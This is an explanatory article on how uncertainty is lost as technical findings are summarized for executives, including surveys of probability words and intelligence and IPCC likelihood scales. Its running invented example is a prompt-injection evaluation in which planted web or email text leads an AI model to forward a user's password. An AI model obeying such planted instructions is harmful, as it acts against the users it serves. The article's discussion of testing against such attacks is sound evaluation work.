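# How uncertainty is lost when technical findings are summarized for executives

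## How a technical finding reaches executives and what can be lost on the way

Executives of large organizations base decisions on technical work that they mostly do not read. An engineer tests a part, or an analyst estimates a risk, and writes a long report. Someone shortens it for a manager, someone else shortens it again for the manager's superior, and the version that reaches the executive may be one line long. Governments also rely on summaries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, begins its reports with a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) run AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to inform decisions about the model. They report the results and their safety judgements in a system card, which they publish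 with the model.

Technical results usually come with hedges and caveats. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "probably". A caveat states a limit on a finding, such as what nobody tested, the conditions under which the finding holds, or how weak the evidence is. Writers tend to drop both as they shorten the text. Certainty inflation occurs when a rewritten claim sounds more certain than its source.

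A well-known case is the American intelligence estimate of 2002 on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) quotes a 2014 review by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, which concluded that several qualifiers disappeared when the estimate became an executive summary, and that people treated its conclusions as more definite the higher the draft rose. Officials do sometimes shade reports to suit themselves, but the concern here is loss that happens without any intent to deceive.

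### One result in five documents

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI model that reads web pages and email for its users. An attacker can plant text in a page or a message that instructs the model to do something the user never asked for, such as forwarding a password. A hijack occurs when the model carries out the planted instruction. Three analysts test the new model and its predecessor, and one of them writes notes, which are then rewritten four times.

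| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst's notes | "Web pages: 12 hijacks in 400 trials for the new model (3%, 95% interval 1.7 to 5.2%), 36 in 400 for the old one (9%). Email: 9 in 100 against 12 in 100, too close to call. English only. We wrote all the attacks ourselves and none of them adapted to the model's defences. I'd say 70% that web hijacks at least halve in real use, but that rests on one set of attacks, run once. Priya thinks our attacks look too much like the training data to tell us anything." |
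| Technical report | "On English-language web pages the new model had a hijack rate of 3% (95% interval 1.7 to 5.2%), against 9% for its predecessor. For email the rates were 9% and 12%. The results suggest that the new training reduces hijacks, and the improvement is likely to carry over to real use. The attacks did not adapt to the model's defences." |
| Executive summary | "The new training reduces hijacks by more than half across web pages and email, and the improvement is likely to carry over to real use. All tests were in English." |
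| Slide | "Hijacks down by two-thirds. Likely to hold in real use." |
| Spoken sentence | "The new model fixes the hijacking problem." |

The technical report replaces "70%" with "likely" and "at least halve" with "the improvement", which could be of any size. It omits the remark about one set of attacks, run once. It also omits Priya's concern, because a report presents a single view and two of the three analysts did not share her concern.

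The writer of the executive summary changes "suggest that the new training reduces" to "reduces", and drops the interval and the sentence about attacks that did not adapt. The phrase "by more than half" comes from pooling the two tests, which gives a 56% fall, from 48 hijacks in 500 trials to 21 in 500. That figure is correct, but the drop of 27 hijacks includes 24 on web pages, and the analysts could not tell whether the models differed on email.

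Whoever makes the slide wants a stronger number and goes back to the technical report to find one. The rate on web pages fell from 9% to 3%, so the slide says "two-thirds", but it leaves out "on web pages", which doesn't fit on the line, and "English". In the meeting, a manager looks at the slide and says "fixes", dropping the last hedge, "likely". Each writer could defend every edit up to the slide by citing a page in one of the earlier documents.

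### What was uncertain in the notes

The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses risk, defines uncertainty as a lack of precise knowledge of what the truth is. This definition covers several different things in the analyst's notes, and someone rewriting the notes can lose any one of them while keeping the rest.

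Sampling error is the error that comes from observing some trials and not all the trials there could be. If the analysts ran their 400 web trials again they would probably not get exactly 12 hijacks, and the interval from 1.7% to 5.2% shows roughly how far off the 3% may be. More trials would narrow it. (A test with no hijacks at all would still leave some.)

Likelihood is how probable a stated event or claim is judged to be, here the 70%. A verbal probability is a word or phrase that expresses a chance without a number, such as "likely" or "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, wanted intelligence writers to use a fixed set of these phrases, each tied to a numerical range. He called them words of estimative probability.

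Evidential confidence is how good the evidence behind a judgement is, which differs from how probable the claim is. Two teams could both judge a claim 70% likely, one after testing ten sets of attacks over a year and the other after far less testing. A new, surprising result should change the first team's estimate hardly at all and the second team's a great deal.

A finding is limited in scope when some conditions have not been tested, such as other languages or attackers who study the model and change their approach. Running more trials of the same kind does not remove these limits.

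Averaging can also hide disagreement among analysts, which an executive might well want to know about. An average estimate of 70% could come from three analysts who each think 70%, or from two who think 85% and one who thinks 40%.

Linguistic research on scientific writing classifies uncertainty a little differently. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, propose six aspects of a finding that a writer can present as certain or uncertain, including its numbers and the conditions under which it holds. Disagreement among authors is not one of the six, perhaps because a single sentence about a finding seldom shows any.

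### How it goes missing

The simplest way for a summary to lose uncertainty is to leave out a hedge. Hedges are easy to drop because they are short and the sentence still reads well without them. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) cites a 2001 study by Horn, which found that scientists often leave out the hedges when they paraphrase hedged statements from the literature.

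Graeber and his co-authors measured deletion in an online experiment with more than 5,000 participants. Some of them heard a one-minute economic forecast and passed it on in a voice message. The experimenters varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether it sounded reliable or unreliable. Other people then heard either an original or a retelling. Those who heard originals rated the reliable forecasts 1.18 standard deviations more reliable than the unreliable ones. Among those who heard retellings, the difference was 0.12, so one retelling removed 91% of it. The corresponding loss for the direction of the forecast was 34%. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability at all. Lack of room cannot be the whole reason, because the longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30% of them mentioned it.

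The speakers' intentions do not explain the result either, since they were paid more the more closely their message reproduced the original's effect on listeners. Asked afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecast was, and they rated this as no less important to pass on than the forecast itself. When the experimenters added an on-screen reminder to convey both, reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast. Graeber and colleagues conclude that reliability mostly fails to come to mind while a person is speaking.

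Leaving out information about reliability does not by itself make claims sound more certain overall, though. A summary can omit the evidence for a strong finding as well as the caveats on a weak one. In these experiments, unreliable forecasts came to seem more reliable and reliable ones less so, by similar amounts, so average perceived reliability did not change.

Summaries can lose uncertainty by replacing a word with a stronger one, as when "suggest" became "reduces" and then "fixes". *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, compared claims with their evidence and examined the wording of the overstated ones. The more overstated a claim was, the more it relied on words expressing certainty about probability ("will", "guaranteed") and extent ("fully", "completely", "exactly"), and on precise or absolute quantities. These claims came from the papers themselves, so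 some of the overstatement is present before anyone summarizes the findings.

When a summary merges findings of unequal strength into one sentence, readers take the weak finding for a strong one, as happened with the email result in the executive summary. Reporting only the clearest result has a similar effect. A writer with room for one number naturally picks the easiest to state, which tends to be large. The slide's "two-thirds" is correct, but it comes from the test with the best outcome.

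Finally, uncertainty can be lost even when the wording stays the same. If an analyst writes "likely" to mean a 70% chance and an executive reads it as 95%, the executive will think the finding is more certain than the analyst meant.

When a finding is rewritten several times, information can be lost for two reasons at once. The summary effect is loss from shortening a text. The telephone effect, named after the children's game, is loss from rewriting an earlier rewriting instead of the original. Experimenters can separate the two by having some people shorten the original directly. Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, a report for the US Army, repeats an extreme story from the Vietnam War in which shortening can hardly have been to blame. A division headquarters ordered that troops must on no occasion burn down hamlets. The brigade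 lengthened the order, telling the battalion not to burn any unless it was absolutely convinced that the Viet Cong were in them. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any Viet Cong were there, and the company commander told his men to burn it. The story is one reporter's anecdote, and it concerns an order passed down rather than a finding passed up, but the required certainty fell at each level, from "absolutely convinced" to "think" to no condition at all.

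### Uncertainty absorption

Huber and Richard Daft write in a chapter that organizations summarize messages because people would be overwhelmed if they had to process them all in full. A set of numbers is therefore replaced by its average, and a long report by its recommendations. The chapter distinguishes summarizing, which shortens a message and keeps its meaning, from modification, which distorts the meaning and may be "conscious or unconscious, well-intended or malicious". By these definitions, a writer who leaves out a caveat that mattered has modified the message, even if the writer only meant to summarize it. Someone who reads only the short version cannot tell whether the message was summarized or modified.

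*Organizations*, by the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon (1958; second edition 1993), uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. In the invented case, the evidence is the record of a thousand trials, 500 for each model. Reading it all might take an executive a week, and most executives would interpret it less well than the analysts did. Reading "The new training reduces hijacks" takes three seconds. If everybody above the person who makes the inference accepts it, nobody has to make it again, and a large organization could not function otherwise.

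An executive who receives only the conclusion can no longer check it. Many different sets of trials would have led to the sentence "Hijacks down by two-thirds", and it doesn't show which occurred. The executive cannot work back from it to the email result, compute an interval, or notice that all the attacks came from the same three people. The executive can only judge the team that sent it, by whether that team has usually been right. This gives considerable influence to whoever turned the evidence into a conclusion, who may be junior and may not know that anyone was relying on the wording.

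Absorption, in which a conclusion is passed on without its evidence, can still preserve uncertainty. The analyst could have written, "Probably at least halved on web pages, but the evidence is thin and one of us disagrees." But the hedges are then the reader's only sign of how strong the evidence is, and if a later writer removes them, the reader cannot tell that they are missing.

### Two sums

Suppose that each of the four people who rewrite the analyst's result keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8. These are fairly careful people. The caveat reaches the spoken sentence with probability

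0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

so it is more likely to be missing than present. If there are five caveats, and each fares independently of the others, all five arrive with probability 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1%.

The calculation assumes that every rewriter has the same chance of keeping the caveat, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, and that nobody restores a lost caveat. Both assumptions can be wrong. The person who made the slide went back to the technical report for a better number, and someone who does that can also recover a caveat. Some kinds of caveat may also be more likely to survive than others. If four in five are of a kind that everyone keeps and the fifth is of a kind that everyone drops, 80% survive the first step and the same 80% survive the fourth. The 0.8 is also an assumption, not a measurement. The speakers in the forecast experiments, who worked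 from memory rather than from a page, did much worse.

Suppose a report contains five independent findings, each 80% likely to be correct. The probability that all five are correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a summary states all five as certain, each sentence exaggerates only mildly, but the odds are about two to one that the summary contains at least one error.

When five findings are each 80% likely to be correct, the probability that all five are correct depends heavily on whether they are independent. If they all rely on the same instrument, and are right when it works and wrong when it doesn't, that probability is also 80%. If exactly one of the five must be false and nobody knows which, the probability is zero. A reader who doesn't know how the findings are related can conclude only that the probability is somewhere between zero and 80%.

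What the summary asserts also matters. Adams and Levine, in *On Uncertainties in Deductive Inferences*, consider data on the political allegiance of 1,000 people, where each item is probable enough to accept by itself. It seems reasonable to conclude from the data that at least 600 of the people are Democrats, because that conclusion does not depend on any one item being right. Similarly, with five independent findings at 80%, the probability that at least three are correct is 0.94. Reporting that most of the findings are probably correct therefore takes fewer words than listing all five as facts, and is much more likely to be right.

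### Caveats that a summary can do without

A summary doesn't need to keep every caveat. It has to leave out most of its source, and a reader with many documents to get through is better off for it. When every claim carries several qualifications, the reader can also miss the one that matters. A sensible test for each caveat is whether it could change the decision. If it couldn't, dropping it does no harm. Decision theorists value information in the same way, since a fact is worth nothing to a decision-maker if the same choice is best however the fact turns out.

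Suppose the company plans to launch only in English-speaking countries and will release each feature if its hijack rate is below 10%. The summary can then omit "English only". It can also omit the interval around the web result, because even the upper end, 5.2%, is well below the limit. It has to keep the email result, because the new model's rate there was 9% in only 100 trials, which gives an interval from about 5% to 16%. An executive who saw that might release web browsing and hold email back. By this test, the executive summary in the example was wrong to keep "English" and bury email.

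The test is hard to apply because caveats that are harmless separately can matter together. Suppose that attackers who adapt would succeed twice as often as the analysts' fixed attacks. Doubling the web rate gives 6%, which is still acceptable, and so is the upper end of the interval, 5.2%. A writer who considers the two caveats separately will therefore drop both. But doubling the upper end gives 10.4%, which is over the limit.

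Whoever applies the test also has to know what the decision is, and the analyst or the person making the slide often does not. Documents also stay in circulation after decisions change. A year later, somebody may reuse the slide to argue for a launch in Brazil. The words "English only" would now matter, but they were rightly dropped the first time.

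## What readers take probability words to mean

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds he and his colleagues had had in mind. Kent replied that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

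Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the members had gone over the text together and still failed to understand one another. He wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on words without really agreeing on the judgements.

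The phrase reached its readers exactly as the Board approved it, but they could not tell from it how likely an attack was, or that the estimates of the people who wrote it differed by as much as 60 percentage points.

### Surveys of probability words

One phrase and a handful of officials don't show how common the problem is. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave the chance out of 100, in steps of ten, that each of 41 expressions conveyed to them. The policy officers had a shorter list. Anyone who thought an expression had no numerical meaning could mark it "not applicable".

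Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers lay within 10 points of the most common one and fewer than 20% of respondents had rejected the question. Sixteen of the 41 expressions met both conditions. For "almost certainly", 99% of analysts came within 10 points of 90, and for "probably", 90% came within 10 points of 75. "Serious possibility" fell well short. Its answers had two peaks, and only 49% of analysts were near the most common answer of 60. Wark gives the significant range as 25 to 95, so the Board's disagreement over the phrase in 1951 was fairly typical.

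Several hedges common in technical writing also failed. The most common answer for "suggests" was 60, and 58% of analysts answered near it. For "indicates that", it was 70, with 51% near it. At least a fifth of the analysts rejected "seems" and "reportedly" altogether. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that people in the same office had filled in the forms together, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

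In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that the average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller similarly found that physicians, medical students and other medical professionals gave nearly the same median values to 12 expressions.

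Stable averages make a probability word usable as a label for a number, but they provide little evidence that a particular writer and reader have the same number in mind. An average can hide disagreement among readers, just as it can among analysts.

*CAPphrase* (Kucharski, 2026) provides individual answers from an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. They gave each of 19 phrases, shown in random order, a number from 0 to 100, and also chose which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) gives medians and percentiles for the 5,174 sets of answers. The table compares some of these figures with the answers of Wark's analysts, who saw slightly different forms of the words ("probably" for "probable", "may" for "may happen").

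| Phrase | Median, 2026 | Middle 80% of answers, 2026 | Most common answer, 1964 | Analysts within 10 points of it, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90 to 99 | 90 | 99% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 75 to 95 | 90 | 80% |
| Probable | 75 | 60 to 85 | 75 | 90% |
| Likely | 75 | 60 to 85 | 70 | 83% |
| Better than even | 60 | 51 to 65 | 60 | 78% |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 25 to 80 | not asked | not asked |
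| May happen | 40 | 20 to 60 | 50 | 73% |
| Might happen | 40 | 15 to 60 | 50 | 66% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 5 to 30 | 20 | 80% |

The typical meanings of "likely", "unlikely" and "almost certain" have hardly changed in sixty years. People agree closely on terms near the top of the scale, and even more closely on "about even", which at least four in five put at exactly 50%. Their interpretations vary widely for "may", "might" and "could", and most of all for "realistic possibility", which a tenth of respondents took to mean 25% or less and another tenth took to mean 80% or more. British intelligence analysts officially use that phrase for a chance of 40 to 50%.

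Some of this spread comes from people misreading the question rather than understanding a word differently. Kucharski removes extreme answers from his analysis because someone may, for example, have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Thimons kept them in, so the percentiles are a better guide than the standard deviations for such phrases. Nationality explains very little. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, estimates that Americans gave numbers only 1.03 times as high as British people did for the same phrase. The respondents chose to take a quiz about probability words, though, and most were native English speakers, so a more mixed readership might well disagree more.

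Of the common probability words, "possible" is the one readers interpret least consistently. Mosteller and Youtz found stable averages for the other words but not for this one. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), a study of how language models interpret such words, puts the human average for "possible" at about 37%, but it describes two clusters of readers, one near zero and one near 50%, so hardly any reader takes the word to mean 37%.

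Kent described two uses of "possible". It can mean only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, as when any of ten horses in a race could win, or it can mean a fairly low chance, somewhere below "probable". Photo-interpreters at the time used it differently. They called an installation a "possible" missile site when that was a reasonable reading of the picture and more likely than the others they had considered. Kent would have called such a site "probable". An engineer who writes that a failure is possible may mean that no test has excluded it, while a manager may take it to mean that the chances are about even.

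Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" to a probability word roughly halves the distance between its meaning and the end of the scale. Kucharski's data fit this rule well, at least for "highly". The mean for "likely" was 72.6, which is 27.4 points short of certainty. Halving that distance puts "highly likely" at 86.3, and the actual mean was 85.3. So if a writer cuts "highly" to save space, the finding sounds less certain than it was, and readers will think it about twice as likely to be wrong.

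### Scatter and drift

These surveys show that different readers attach different numbers to the same word. They show little sign of certainty inflation, which is a consistent shift toward greater certainty. In the hijacking example, the writer of the technical report replaced "70%" with "likely", which the median reader would have taken as 75%. An executive could read "likely" as 95%, but fewer than one in ten people in the quiz put it above 85%, and about as many put it at 60% or less.

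Wark's results even lean the other way. The policy officers, for whom the analysts were writing, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts did. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80, against the analysts' 90, and for "probably" it was 70 against 75. ("Serious possibility" was an exception, at 70 against 60.)

People still interpret the same word differently enough to affect decisions. In Thimons's figures, the standard deviation of answers for "likely" is 10.3 points. If a writer and a reader are two people picked at random from the quiz, the difference between their numbers has a standard deviation of 10.3 × √2, or about 15 points. The corresponding figure for "realistic possibility" is 29 points. Two executives who would each approve a launch only at a probability of 80% or above could easily read the same sentence and make opposite decisions.

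The two kinds of error also build up differently along a chain. Suppose four people in turn each read a word, turn it into a number, and choose a new word to pass on, each adding an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. After four steps, the combined error has a standard deviation of 10 × √4, or 20 points, but its average is still zero. If each person instead raised the claim by 5 points, it would arrive 20 points too high every time. An executive reading a hundred findings would be too sure of some and not sure enough of others in the first case, and too sure of all of them in the second. If people copy a word unchanged, neither kind of error arises until somebody has to act on it.

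### What shifts a reading

Most surveys ask about probability words on their own, but readers of a report meet them in sentences. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) cites Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 finding that people agree more about these words out of context than in statements such as political forecasts. Similarly, 16 of Wark's 41 isolated expressions reached a consensus, but only 5 of the 20 judgements he asked for about real sentences did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those sentences were long and convoluted. Where he could match an isolated word with a sentence, the most common answers were within 10 points of each other.

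Readers interpret probability words partly by the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen anyway. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports an experiment in which students read forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. Students gave higher numbers to "possible", and to words for higher probabilities, when the event was more common to begin with. So if an engineer writes that a delay is possible, a manager whose projects usually run late will probably take that to mean a higher probability than a manager whose projects usually finish on time.

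Readers can count the same information twice when they interpret a probability word. An engineer who calls a failure "unlikely" and means 20% has presumably already accounted for how rare such failures are. A reader who also knows they are rare may adjust for that again and take "unlikely" to mean 5%.

The number people attach to a probability word also depends on how bad the event would be. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about conditions as different as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. Answers depended on how severe and how common the condition seemed. These two effects are hard to separate because severe illnesses are often rare. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor commonness explained.

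Stating a probability as a number only partly prevents context from changing how readers interpret it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the event felt on a scale without numbers. The ratings still varied with the context. Context may also affect how people remember a number. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people put the risk of catching malaria on a trip into words. Those who had read that the trip was to Calcutta later remembered a higher numerical risk than those who had read that it was to Honolulu.

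Probability phrases also differ in whether they draw attention to an event happening or not happening. "There is a small possibility of flooding" does the former and "flooding is unlikely" the latter, though the chance may be the same. Psychologists test this by asking people to add "because" and a reason to each phrase. People tend to say that the river is close after the first phrase and that it is far away after the second.

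*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants recruited in the United Kingdom. In one, 481 people judged either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Their average estimates of the probability were close, at 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, against 20% of the others. They were also more inclined to think that a scientist who used the phrase was disagreeing with other scientists (48% against 22%). When asked to pick an amount of sea-level rise that fitted the phrase, 60% of the "unlikely" group chose one that no model in the graph had produced, compared with 11% of the "small possibility" group. A survey that only converts words into numbers would not detect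 these differences and, if anything, would rank "unlikely" as the stronger warning.

In another experiment Juanchich and colleagues attributed a projection of 3°C of warming to the IPCC. People who read that it was "unlikely" guessed that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree. With "a small probability" the guess was 59, and with "a 10–33% probability" it was 62, so the numerical range had a similar effect to the positive phrase. Participants' concern did not differ between the wordings in this experiment, although it did in a later one. The effect on perceived agreement was weak or absent when the projected value went beyond what participants already expected. All the participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for officials or executives.

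Kent wrote in a 1964 footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound much more negative than intended. Summarizing can cause the same problem because "unlikely" is the shorter wording. Changing "there is a small possibility that the seal will fail" to "seal failure is unlikely" saves several words without changing the probability, but it draws the reader's attention away from the possible failure and toward the seal holding.

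### Why writers keep using words

Although people interpret probability words so differently, speakers still tend to prefer them to numbers, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990) described this mismatch, which psychologists call the communication preference paradox. Other experiments from the same period found the same pattern on average, though the preference for numbers is weaker when the chance itself is known only roughly.

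Almost everyone between the analyst and the executive hears a finding and then passes it on. A manager may press the analyst for a figure and then tell the director that the outcome is "likely", so the number can be lost the first time the finding is retold.

Words are easier to produce than numbers, and some writers believe that their readers can't cope with probabilities. Beyth-Marom suggested that writers also choose words because they make a judgement harder to check. No attack came after the 1951 warning of "a serious possibility", but whoever wrote it could have claimed to be right either way. A single forecast of 65% can't be proved wrong either, but someone who makes a hundred such forecasts can count how many came true.

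A better defence of using words instead of numbers is that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Kent heard this argument from colleagues he disparagingly called the "poets". They thought a writer would look silly giving definite odds when everybody knew there was too little evidence for them. Kent partly agreed. He had abandoned his own first list of probability words, which had eleven grades, because its distinctions were finer than intelligence data could justify.

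In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information, using 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events. They rounded the forecasts to categories that correspond to common verbal probabilities, including those that intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and compared their accuracy with that of the originals. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions did carry information.

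A small calculation shows where such a loss can come from. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take an event with a true chance of 2%. A forecaster who says 2% has an expected penalty of

0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196.

If the forecaster writes "unlikely" and the reader takes that as 20%, the expected penalty is

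0.02 × 0.80² + 0.98 × 0.20² = 0.052,

which is more than two and a half times as large. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which forecasts mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. A co-author, Barbara Mellers, added that coarse categories discard most from the best forecasters. She also accepted that false precision can be a real problem elsewhere.

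The test favoured words by giving each category a fixed value, as though every reader understood it identically. Real readers interpret the same word differently, which adds to the information lost in rounding. The test also favoured numbers, because the forecasters were competing in a tournament on questions that had clear answers and could learn from how earlier ones had turned out. An analyst who judges whether a new AI model will behave in real use as it did in tests usually has no such record, so the difference between that analyst's 70% and 75% may mean nothing.

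However, the phrase "serious possibility" concealed the larger difference between 20% and 65%, which matters a good deal. A similar misunderstanding occurred before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which General Gray, in 1977, still regretted not insisting on figures, because people had misunderstood what the Joint Chiefs of Staff meant by "fair" when they assessed the plan.

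Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions. The number can be a range. In 1951 the Board could have written that its members' estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 20% to 80%. That would have looked like an unimpressive result from some twenty experts, but the State Department would have known that the members disagreed.

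## Whether official scales of probability words work

An organization that wants all its readers to understand "likely" the same way can publish a scale that gives each approved word a range of probabilities. Kent drew one up after the misunderstanding of 1951. American intelligence agencies and the IPCC now have their own scales, and psychologists have tested how well readers follow them.

### Three scales

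Kent built his scale with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board of National Estimates. They chose five probabilities, allowed some room on either side of each, and then looked for words to match. Writers could use synonyms, so "likely" and "we believe" meant the same as "probable". Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled out modified forms such as "serious possibility".

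The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets their current scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The IPCC sets its own in a guidance note for authors. The table shows Kent's "give or take" figures as ranges.

| 1964 table | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87 to 99% | Almost certain: 95 to 99% | Virtually certain: 99 to 100% |
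| no term | Very likely: 80 to 95% | Very likely: 90 to 100% |
| Probable: 63 to 87% | Likely: 55 to 80% | Likely: 66 to 100% |
| Chances about even: 40 to 60% | Roughly even chance: 45 to 55% | More likely than not: 50 to 100% |
| Probably not: 20 to 40% | Unlikely: 20 to 45% | Unlikely: 0 to 33% |
| no term | Very unlikely: 5 to 20% | Very unlikely: 0 to 10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2 to 12% | Almost no chance: 1 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0 to 1% |

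American analysts call an event with a 62% chance "likely". IPCC authors can't, because their "likely" starts at 66%. Kent's table has no word for 62%, which falls in a gap between "chances about even" and "probable". NATO uses "likely" for 60 to 90%. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the American scale with the one that British Defence Intelligence used at the time, and found different numbers for every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20 to 45% on the American scale and 15 to 20% on the British one. Someone who compiles a briefing from several such sources can therefore use "unlikely" in two or three senses, even if they copy every word faithfully.

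The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Its "likely" runs from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Many readers will assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, because they expect an author to use the stronger term when it applies. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) calls the intended meaning unintuitive.

The overlap in the IPCC's scale is useful when a team has good evidence that a chance is at least 66% but no evidence about whether it exceeds 90%. The team can express exactly that with the IPCC's "likely". American analysts have no word for it, because their "likely" stops at 80%.

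### Why Kent's office resisted

Some of Kent's colleagues liked his table enough to propose printing it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others in senior positions never found out what it was about, and a good many looked at it and laughed. The "poets", who objected to stating definite odds on thin evidence, also argued that as many readers as writers were poets, and that such readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully a writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

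Kent also came to think that nobody could enforce a fixed vocabulary. Limiting writers to five phrases would have made the prose unbearable, and the most senior people revised estimates last. No drafter was going to tell the head of the CIA that his change broke the rules. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and nagged his associates instead, which won him a few converts.

### Trials of the IPCC's words

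In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers to the probability words. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table defining the words, and a third saw the numbers next to the word in each sentence. Even people who had the table departed from the official meanings. Those who saw the numbers in the sentence came closest to them.

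The same three researchers later ran a larger American survey, and Wintle and colleagues report its results. The share of best estimates that fell inside the official range was 21% with no guidance, 19% with the table and 30% with numbers in the sentence, so the table did not help. On average, people put "likely" at 54% and "unlikely" at 44%, only 10 points apart, although IPCC authors use those words for opposite judgements.

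A replication published in 2014 used 25 samples in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes nearly 11,000 usable responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table defining the probability words or with the numbers printed beside the words. In every sample, they took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers raised the average share of answers inside the official range from 27% to 40% and made interpretations more similar across languages. Participants opened the table only about one time in eight, so it had little chance to help.

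Even with the numbers in front of them, readers gave answers outside the official range 60% of the time. Some may have been giving their own opinion of the claim, although they were asked what the IPCC's authors meant. In the American survey, the answers varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

The IPCC's limits are also strict. Taking "very likely" to mean 85% is too low on the IPCC's scale but correct on the American one. Readers' estimates are therefore closer to 50% than the IPCC intended partly because of where it set its limits, though that can't explain why readers put "likely" at 54%.

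The IPCC amended its guidance partly in response to the 2009 trial, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*, a post by one of Budescu's co-authors on the site Shaping Tomorrow's World. The amended guidance explicitly states that "likely" extends to 100%. But the numbers stayed in a footnote to the summary for policymakers and a box in the technical report, Mother Jones reported in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Budescu told the magazine that the IPCC was trying sensible things but was "slow in adjusting".

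### Trials of intelligence scales

The ranges in Directive 203 do not overlap, which should make them easier to follow. Wintle and colleagues tested the ranges on 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Participants read eight statements from American intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the analysts had in mind. The researchers varied how participants could find the official numbers.

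| Where the numbers were | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In the sentence | 66% | 82% |

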